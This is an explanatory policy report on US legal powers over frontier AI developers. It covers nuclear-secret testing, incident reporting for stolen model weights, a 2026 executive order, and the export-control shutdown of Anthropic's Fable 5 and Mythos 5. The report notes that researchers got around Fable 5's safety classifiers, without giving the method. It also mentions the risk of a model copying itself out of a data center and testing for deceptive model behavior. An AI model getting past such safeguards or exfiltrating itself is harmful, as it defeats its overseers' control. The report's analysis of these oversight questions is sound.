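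Companies take part in this work voluntarily. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that President Biden issued a national security memorandum in October 2024 that called on the Energy Department to help with AI security. Such a memorandum can direct an agency to offer tests, but it does not require a private company to submit a model. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced broader testing agreements with those three companies in May 2026, building on earlier voluntary ones. These agreements do not require a company to submit a model either.

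When a developer agrees to a test, it gets expert advice on whether its safeguards protect nuclear secrets, and the government sees the model without having to win a lawsuit first. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline the test, and neither the NNSA nor the laboratories can delay a release just because the model performed badly. To delay one, the department would have to prove in court that a violation of the Atomic Energy Act was coming.

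The ATOMIC Act, a bill in Congress, would make cooperation compulsory for the largest companies. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and it went to the House Science Committee, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). The bill would cover developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. They would have to give the Energy Department secure access to their systems and enough technical information to test them, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). The department would look for nuclear risks, including deceptive or unpredictable behavior in high-stakes settings, and report to Congress each year for seven years.

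The sponsors present the bill as a way to find risks and recommend further laws, not as a requirement that developers get a licence before release. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

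## Do cybersecurity and critical infrastructure powers reach AI developers?

Federal cybersecurity agencies can help an AI developer protect its model's weights from theft, mostly with advice and warnings that the developer may ignore. They have almost no authority over what the model does for an ordinary customer. Preventing theft matters because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Any testing agreement the developer signed with the government would not bind the thief.

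### Sixteen sectors and an adviser

The federal government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water, finance and health care. Each has a lead agency, usually one that already deals with the industry, such as the Treasury for banks and the Energy Department for power companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 within the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates all 16 sectors and leads eight, including information technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes this work as partnerships in which companies and officials hold confidential discussions and exchange information about threats.

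AI has no critical infrastructure sector of its own. In testimony to a House subcommittee in April, retired rear admiral Montgomery (2026) treated data centers as part of the communications and information technology sectors. A model developer probably belongs to the information technology sector too, but membership brings few duties. CISA can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies but not to private companies. Since 2021 it has been able to subpoena internet providers to identify and warn the owners of vulnerable systems. It also regulated security at plants that held dangerous chemicals until Congress let that program lapse in July 2023.

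One argument for keeping CISA an adviser is that a company may speak more freely about a break-in to an agency that cannot punish it. CISA's directives can still hurt a company indirectly. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security used one to make civilian federal agencies remove software made by the Russian security company Kaspersky. A similar directive could take away an AI developer's civilian federal customers, but everyone else could keep using the model.

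### Agencies that can order security measures

Some other agencies can order private companies to protect their systems.

| Agency | Whom it can order | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves and enforces standards from an industry body | Owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid | Access controls, monitoring and recovery plans, with penalties that can exceed $1 million a day |
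| Energy Department | Much the same companies, once the president declares a grid security emergency | Emergency measures to protect the grid |
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Pipelines, railroads, airlines and airports | Security measures and incident reports, without prior public comment in an emergency |
| Coast Guard | Ports, US-flagged ships and offshore facilities | Cybersecurity plans, a responsible officer and incident reports |

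TSA used such a power quickly after criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's computers in May 2021 and the company shut down its pipeline. Within three weeks, TSA ordered the main pipeline operators to report incidents to CISA and name a cybersecurity coordinator. In July it ordered them to adopt specific defences.

If a criminal used a commercial AI model to find a flaw in pipeline control software, TSA could order every major operator to fix the flaw or disconnect the affected equipment. But it would have no clear power to make the developer close the criminal's account or train the model to refuse such requests. The statute lets TSA issue emergency directives to "protect transportation security" and does not expressly limit them to transport companies. However, TSA has used the power on the transport industry, and a court would probably expect much clearer words from Congress before letting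 it regulate AI models.

Grid regulators face a similar limit. A data center that draws hundreds of megawatts might count as a "user" of the grid, but even then the commission's standards could cover only its effect on the power supply, not how the developer guards its weights.

Ordering the operator to repair a flaw protects the pipeline from attacks on that flaw whichever model the attacker uses, including a foreign model or one with published weights. But thousands of operators may have to make the same repair, and small utilities often lack the staff to do it quickly. A developer that blocked the attacker's request would protect all of them from anyone using its service.

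### Reporting stolen weights

In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), partly in response to the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malware in a software company's updates. The law requires a covered organization to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

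These duties do not apply until CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025, and then missed targets in May and September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, and the review was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The text was not yet public when the law firm Wiley published *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* in October. Many commenters had asked for a narrower rule, so the final version may cover less than the 2024 proposal.

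Under the proposal, the rule would apply to any organization in the 16 sectors that is too large to count as a small business, and to some smaller ones, such as certain hospitals and defence contractors. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks estimates the total at about 316,000, according to Poireault (2026), in *US*. The leading AI developers are large enough, so whether the rule covers them depends on whether they belong to a sector. CISA proposed to use the sectors' official plans as a guide. The plan for information technology dates from 2016, and Senator Warner's office (2026) complains that some sectors have gone more than a decade without a new cybersecurity plan, although a presidential memorandum required updates every two years. Still, a company that sells software services to millions of businesses would have trouble arguing that it falls outside information technology.

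The developer would then have to decide whether the theft was serious enough to report. The first of the proposal's four kinds of harm is a "substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of an information system or network, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents*. Copying the weights leaves the original running, so the developer loses only confidentiality. But the weights may be its most valuable secret, so a complete copy should count as a substantial loss. CISA declined to limit reports to critical systems, according to the text on govinfo, so the theft of an unreleased model from a research server could count too.

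Other cases are less clear:

- An intruder reaches the weights but leaves without copying them. Access alone counts only if the intruder came in through a cloud company, another outside service provider or a compromised supplier. If the intruder used a flaw in the developer's own code, the developer would have to report only if the intrusion also caused one of the other harms.
- A firewall stops the intruder. CISA reads the law as requiring actual harm, so the developer need not report a near miss.
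- A rival collects millions of answers through ordinary accounts and trains a cheaper imitation on them, a technique called distillation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, counts distillation among the sector's main threats in ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026). But the rival has not broken into anything, so the developer would probably have nothing to report.
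- A thief takes the weights from a data center that another company runs. The developer would have to report its loss. The data center's owner would have to report only if the rule covered it and the attack also did it serious harm, for example by disrupting so many customers that its own business suffered.

Under CIRCIA, the duty to report falls on the organization that suffers the harm. After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, the victim might have to report, but the developer of the AI agents would not unless the incident had also seriously harmed its own systems. CIRCIA reports would therefore give the government better information about attacks on AI companies than about attacks by their models.

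If an organization fails to report, CISA will be able to subpoena it and refer the matter to the Justice Department. A prompt report would not recover the stolen weights, but CISA could use it to warn other developers about the thief's methods. CISA could not order the developer to improve its security.

Developers that work for the government may face a second duty. Upcoming rules will require federal contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information to meet security standards and report breaches within 72 hours, according to Starks (2026) in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*. But the rules protect the government's information, which would not normally include the weights of a commercial model.

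### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after AI models had become much better at finding software flaws. ARI cites Anthropic's report that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws, compared with a few or a few dozen for models a year earlier. This ability helps both attackers and defenders, and the order tries to give defenders an advantage.

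Its main creation is a clearinghouse for software flaws, which is supposed to confirm that flaws are real, avoid duplicate searches and help get the most urgent repairs out first. Suppose three companies' models find the same flaw in a program that hospitals use. Without coordination, the program's maker gets three reports, perhaps mixed in with hundreds of false alarms, and hospitals may not know which repair to install first. The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on July 14, under the Treasury, Homeland Security and the War Department, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). By then it had begun taking in and ranking flaws, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

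Companies take part voluntarily, and the order gives the clearinghouse no power to make a software company write a patch or a hospital install one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury did not specifically request fiscal 2027 money for the clearinghouse. The report also warns that a federal store of threat data and model details could attract attackers.

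The order also directs CISA to expand AI-based defensive tools and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get them. Where appropriate, these tools may include "covered frontier models", the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Developers can also submit these models for voluntary government testing before release. A small utility could use such a model to find weaknesses in its systems, but would still need someone to fix them.

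Finally, the order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under laws on identity, computer and wire fraud. These laws already covered such crimes, and the order creates no new civil liability, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*.

These provisions create no new duties for private companies. CISA's directives under the order bind only federal agencies. The president also ruled out reading the order's section on frontier models as authority for compulsory licensing (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

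### Should AI be a critical infrastructure sector?

ARI wants the president to make AI a critical infrastructure sector, covering developers, data centers, chips and the platforms that deliver models to users. It applies a four-part test that CISA proposed in 2021. A new sector would qualify if its assets serve a common function, its disruption would cause severe harm, existing arrangements are inadequate, and it would benefit from official coordination. ARI's best argument for severe harm is that many industries depend on a handful of models, so a flaw in one model, or an attack on its developer, could affect all those industries at once.

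American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes a narrower proposal. It would create a 17th critical infrastructure sector for AI data centers alone, with federal standards for physical and digital security, and give CISA more money and staff. This would protect the buildings where model weights are usually stored, but it might not stop a thief from obtaining them through a researcher's laptop.

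Designation can bring benefits including free incident response, security software and live threat intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told the outlet that agencies would fight over who should lead the sector, as he had seen them do over a proposed sector for space. An easier way may be ANCHOR-CI, a program Homeland Security launched in July, which lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Adding a developer this way could also help settle whether CIRCIA covers it.

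But designation alone would not make a developer secure its model weights. ARI implicitly accepts this, since it separately asks Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security standards. In ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an expert named Krell similarly warned that policymakers "trade substance for ceremony" if CISA loses capacity while data centers become more important.

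The legal definition of critical infrastructure also fits catastrophic risk poorly. It covers systems so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would badly damage the country, such as a power station or a model that hospitals rely on. But a model that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous while it is working. An agency whose job is to keep AI services running might even hesitate to recommend shutting one down.

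### What the president could do without Congress

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (*Just Security*, 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that the government should treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. There is a good economic reason to agree, which is that a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on security. A developer whose model weights are stolen loses some of its lead over rivals, but if a hostile government uses those weights for cyberattacks, most of the harm would fall on the public.

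In a June 5 memorandum, the president directed the Defense and Energy Departments, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this could include shared intelligence, joint testing and technical support. Such help could matter a great deal because the NSA has information about foreign hackers that no company can obtain on its own.

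The president can offer all of this under existing powers and can attach security conditions to government contracts. But a general order forcing unwilling AI labs to vet their staff or disconnect their research computers from the internet would need a statute, and critical infrastructure law does not provide one. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Senator Warner has introduced bills to create compulsory federal oversight of frontier models and the data centers that support them, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

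### Thieves, customers and the model itself

Better security would protect the public from people who must steal a model to misuse it. It would not stop a terrorist from buying a subscription and getting around the safeguards, or a developer from publishing the weights, which would make theft unnecessary.

Security against theft could help more with loss of control. Limiting how much data can leave a data center makes it harder for a thief to copy the weights out and for a model to copy itself to another computer. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights could stop a corrupt employee or an AI agent using that employee's password. These are strong reasons to want security standards for developers, even for someone who cares little about trade secrets or foreign spies.

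However, the standards would have to address risks from the model itself. A developer could satisfy rules aimed at human intruders and still give its own AI agents wide access to its research computers. Letting only employees and cleared officials examine a model might make its weights safer, but fewer independent testers could then check the developer's claims about its dangers.

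## Can export controls stop a frontier model?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two frontier models offline within hours, something no FTC order, product recall or weapons law had done. Export controls are the rules on what American companies may send abroad or disclose to foreigners. The order formally applied only to foreign users, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Lawyers disagree over whether Commerce had the power to issue the order, and the dispute ended before a court ruled.

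### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers that block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that were looking for software flaws to repair.

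Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed their findings to the Treasury secretary, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, later gave the administration's side. He said that the bypass could turn Fable 5 into a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

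At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing them, also lost access.

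In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said it had seen evidence only of a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's position in an open letter.

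If Anthropic was right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers, because they could have used other models. However, Anthropic's comparison covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and officials may have worried that someone would extend the method to more dangerous tasks. The government published no technical findings, so outsiders cannot judge how realistic that worry was.

Commerce restored access in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government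 on releasing current and future models, as Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published the results, and officials had told the center earlier that month to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

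This account is hard to reconcile with the government's explanation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. If Anthropic has described CAISI's opinion correctly, the government's own testers thought highly even of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the letter.

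### Is-informed letters and the two provisions

Three departments administer most US export law and sanctions. The State Department controls weapons exports, the Treasury runs sanctions, and Commerce handles dual-use items, which are civilian goods and technology that also have military or similar uses (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). Commerce gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, and it can also restrict an unlisted item if a particular buyer or use is dangerous enough.

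BIS can do this privately by sending one company an is-informed letter, which says that a specified transaction now needs a licence. BIS doesn't have to publish a draft or take comments. Kessler told the committee that these letters also don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

Commerce has regularly sent these letters to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment, naming customers in China that may be involved in weapons work, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In a typical letter, Commerce might tell a manufacturer to stop supplying a certain factory. The June 12 letter instead covered every foreign person in the world, a scope Just Security calls unprecedented.

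One of the two provisions Lutnick cited was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which concerns military intelligence in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in those countries, directly or through diversion, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

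The best argument for applying this rule worldwide is the risk of diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer could evade a ban limited to users in China by opening an account under a false name or through a company in Canada. That argument is weaker for Anthropic's own engineers, whose identities the company knows. The letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the factual basis for the finding of such a use.

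The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The House members understood the next paragraph to require interagency review and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging, and they asked whether Commerce had done either. Kessler answered that "is-informed" letters need no such review. That may be right for a letter about one risky customer, but it doesn't show that Commerce can use a letter to skip the procedure for emerging technology.

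The same section requires the government to consider whether foreign countries are developing the technology, how controls would affect American development, and whether the controls would work. Anthropic's finding that a Chinese model could reproduce the results is relevant to the first and third questions. If a foreign buyer can get the same help from Moonshot, a licence requirement for Anthropic accomplishes little.

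### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Neither provision applies unless there is an export, reexport or transfer to license. The letter covered both sending the models out of the country and "releasing" them to foreign persons inside it. The law treats such a release, called a deemed export, as an export to the person's home country. For example, a company in California that shows a controlled chip design to an engineer from India may need the same licence it would need to email the design to India. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule.

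A Fable 5 customer receives much less than that engineer. The model's weights stay on a server, and the customer sends a prompt and gets text back. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that this is not a release. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that neither seeing an item briefly nor having potential access to it is necessarily a release, because neither reveals the underlying technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

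The essay's best analogy is to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, so giving a foreigner object code inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can, with enough work, recover something like the source from it.

Commerce could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers (distillation). Anthropic has accused foreign developers of doing this. The object-code rule counts against this reply, because someone can also extract technology from object code with hard work, and there is still no release under the law. The argument also applies much better to a company that collects answers on an industrial scale than to a student in Toronto who asks for help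 with an essay.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government. Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to advise the Justice Department on national security, calls the authority plausible because the 2018 act covers intangible technology, the deemed-export rule is established, and BIS had already used is-informed letters to block chip sales. But Rozenshtein thinks it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, which would have been unnecessary if current law plainly covered such use.

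Rozenshtein's analysis and the Harvard Law Review essay are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein finds a plausible basis for some controls on a model, while the essay finds that the particular order Commerce sent goes beyond the rules. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, defends the government more strongly, calling its case persuasive. Loveless argues that the cautious response to a possible leak of dangerous capabilities is to stop the deemed export at once and settle the technical facts later. That is a good reason for Congress to create a power to do so, but the argument assumes that a deemed export was taking place.

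### Weights, answers and foreign employees

Commerce would have a stronger case if it had controlled only the weights, since they are the technology itself. Letting an employee open or copy them probably counts as a release, as the Harvard Law Review essay accepts. But ordinary users of Fable 5 never receive the weights, so an order limited to them would not have cut off any customers. It would have denied access to Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some the company might have needed to repair the safeguards.

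Export controls might also apply to a model's individual answers. The regulations define technology by its content, as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a model's explanation of how to make a controlled radar part can be an export even though no human wrote it. Controlling answers avoids the dispute about release, because the user plainly receives the answer.

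Researchers at the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers by asking straightforward questions about several kinds of military equipment, without trying to defeat any safeguards. Every model gave information in at least one category that would probably need a State Department licence to export. The researchers did not build anything to check the answers, so the test is better evidence of a legal problem for developers than of a military danger. Civil liability for an unlicensed export does not depend on fault, so a developer could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

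A legal theory based on the model's answers supports only a narrow order, in which Commerce tells a developer to block certain information from reaching people without a licence. The June letter did not name any controlled item that Fable 5 would help someone make. To justify cutting off all foreign access, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

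Even a narrow order would be hard to follow. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. The model usually cannot verify who or where the user is, and experts can spend hours deciding whether one piece of information is controlled.

The deemed-export rule can also apply before a model goes on sale, because a foreign employee who uses an internal version with few safeguards might receive controlled information from it. Universities and defence companies manage similar risks with technology control plans, which can include records of who used a system, staff screening and limits on physical access. Export law could therefore place some controls on a developer's internal use of a model, but the rule would not apply to a team made up only of Americans.

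### The Legion LegalTech suit

The only known court challenge to the order came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its platform is built on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The company sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block in the meantime. Anthropic did not join the suit.

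Congress made such cases hard to bring. It exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge a federal agency. A company therefore has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it acted on weak evidence or gave no reasons. Cremean, writing before the shutdown, expected courts to uphold export decisions.

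Legion argued that no statute authorized the order. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, which applies only to powers of vast significance. The reasoning behind the order would let Commerce switch off any hosted model for every foreign user, and Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users, though Commerce could have answered that it had restricted only two products from one company.

The court never ruled on these arguments, because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

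Export cases have ended this way before. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit dismissed an appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment after the State Department abandoned its policy of refusing a company's applications to export defence articles. Legion might have argued that its case was not moot because Commerce had kept the right to reimpose the controls, but a small company whose software works again has little reason to pay for more litigation. Commerce can thus use an order that lasts 18 days to win concessions from a developer long before a judge decides whether the order was lawful.

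The Atlantic Council proposes making such orders easier to contest. Before suspending public access to a model, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency that also has milder options. A narrow bypass might then lead to a repair and closer monitoring, with emergency orders reserved for acute threats. In June, Commerce had no published scale of responses. It was also unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon.

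### Emergency economic powers

The government might have avoided the argument about releases by using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). This 1977 law lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A subscription to Fable 5 is a transaction even if the subscriber receives no technology. The Treasury administers most sanctions under the law, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

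The Berman Amendment, however, bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials" such as publications and films. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exception to block restrictions on TikTok. Legion argued that it also protected Fable 5 and its answers. The Treasury applies the exception to materials that already exist, and a model composes its answer only after the customer asks, so the government could argue that Fable 5 is a made-to-order service. No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot counts as informational material or as a service.

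The president would also need a suitable emergency. The closest existing one, declared in Executive Order 13873, concerns foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American communications technology. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the government designed that order for imports and that it requires officials to identify the adversaries. Because a company in Toronto is not a foreign adversary, the order would not justify cutting it off. The president could declare a new emergency about AI models, but would then have to describe the foreign threat that justified cutting off customers in every allied country.

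In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs President Trump had imposed under IEEPA. The major questions doctrine was central to that decision, according to Rasser, and Legion relied on it. The ruling may harm an AI order less than it first appears, because a tariff is a tax, whereas presidents have used IEEPA to block transactions for decades. A ban on selling model access to the Chinese military would look much like those earlier sanctions, but a ban on selling it to all foreigners would not.

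### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control frontier models through a published regulation, the AI diffusion rule. The rule added entry 4E091 to Commerce's control list, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies could have read the rule and known in advance which models needed a licence.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule because it would have "stifled American innovation". *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie 2026) reports that BIS was still not enforcing the entry when the Fable 5 dispute began. Commerce therefore had no general rule on weights to apply to Anthropic. It sent the letter thirteen months after the announcement and ten days after the president signed an executive order that relied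 on voluntary testing.

The diffusion rule would not have solved the legal problem in any case. It would have required a licence to copy a model's weights to a data center abroad, or perhaps to let a foreign employee handle them, but not to let the model answer a foreigner's question from a US server.

### Published software and the encryption cases

Section 734.7 of the export regulations exempts most published software and technology, meaning material available to the public without restrictions on sharing it. The Harvard Law Review essay says Anthropic could plausibly have used this exemption because Fable 5 was so widely available. That seems doubtful, since Anthropic sold access to the model and never gave the public a copy to share.

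Commerce's own theory would make the exemption more relevant, though. If every customer who sends a prompt receives the model, then Anthropic released it to hundreds of millions of people, which begins to look like publication. Otherwise, it is hard to see what Anthropic exported to its customers. Commerce could avoid this problem by pointing to restrictions in Anthropic's terms of service, but rules about copies are still a poor fit for a service that doesn't distribute any.

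The exemption partly reflects the First Amendment, which became a serious obstacle to export controls in the 1990s. At the time, the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to publish it online. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, sued to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case. The government then settled and let Bernstein publish, as Lawfare recounts.

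In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government can still restrict protected speech if it has a strong enough reason, and the court did not hold that every licensing rule was unconstitutional. The *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn and is not binding, although other courts have often cited it.

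These cases are hard to apply to model weights because a programmer can learn a technique from a page of source code but almost nothing from a file of several hundred billion numbers. A court could therefore treat weights as a machine part and agree with Mark and Scher that the First Amendment probably does not protect them. Lawfare has also published the opposite view, that language models deserve strong protection because developers make them from human expression and use them to produce more of it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless.

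Commerce has narrowed the exemption before. It still controls some published encryption software, and in 2020 it began controlling certain files for 3D-printing guns, even if someone posts them openly online. Those files are a closer precedent for dangerous weights than Bernstein's paper because they let a machine make a weapon. Commerce could write a similar exception for models that fail a specified safety test, though it would have to defend the rule against the same constitutional objections.

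### Open-weight models

Without such an exception, a developer that publishes its weights largely escapes export controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticizes the diffusion rule for also excluding published weights. Commerce could therefore restrict Fable 5, which Anthropic monitors and can withdraw, while leaving unrestricted an equally capable model that anyone can download and alter.

Export controls may apply to a model's weights just before the developer publishes them. Until then the weights are unpublished technology, and uploading them to a public website sends them to every country at once. An is-informed letter from Commerce that arrived before the upload could arguably require a licence for it. Commerce would have to know about the model and the plan to release it, and it has no general rule requiring developers to announce a release. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls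 Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after the upload, but only if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese developers, and American export law generally does not control what those developers publish. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations have signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare. Sanctions could discourage American cloud companies from hosting a Chinese model, but they would do little about the copies people already have on their own computers.

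### Nationality and safety

Export controls depend on who receives a technology and what they might do with it, not on whether it is safe for Americans to use. Commerce applied that test in June, when it allowed Mythos 5 to return before Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but officials had approved the organizations that would use it. This order made sense as a precaution against foreign spies, but a product-safety regulator would more likely have started with Fable 5 because it was harder to misuse.

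The June 12 letter did not cover an American who wanted to attack a hospital's computers, or a loss of control over a model in an American data center with only American staff. Just Security similarly argues that export controls on open-weight models do little about misuse within the United States.

If Americans needed protection from Fable 5, the order provided it only because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality. An obvious way for any developer to prepare for another such letter would be to find a reliable way to identify foreign users. The developer could then comply by cutting them off that evening, and everyone else in the United States could keep using the model that had alarmed the government.

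## Can the government make developers report on models or submit them for testing?

In June, Commerce cut off Anthropic's models three days after their release, reportedly because Amazon researchers had found a weakness. If developers had to report their own test results or submit models for government testing, officials could learn of such problems before a launch. The Defense Production Act probably lets the government require some reports, but no statute clearly lets it require a developer to submit a new model for testing, so it has to ask. Two weeks after the Anthropic shutdown, it asked OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did.

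### What the Defense Production Act allows

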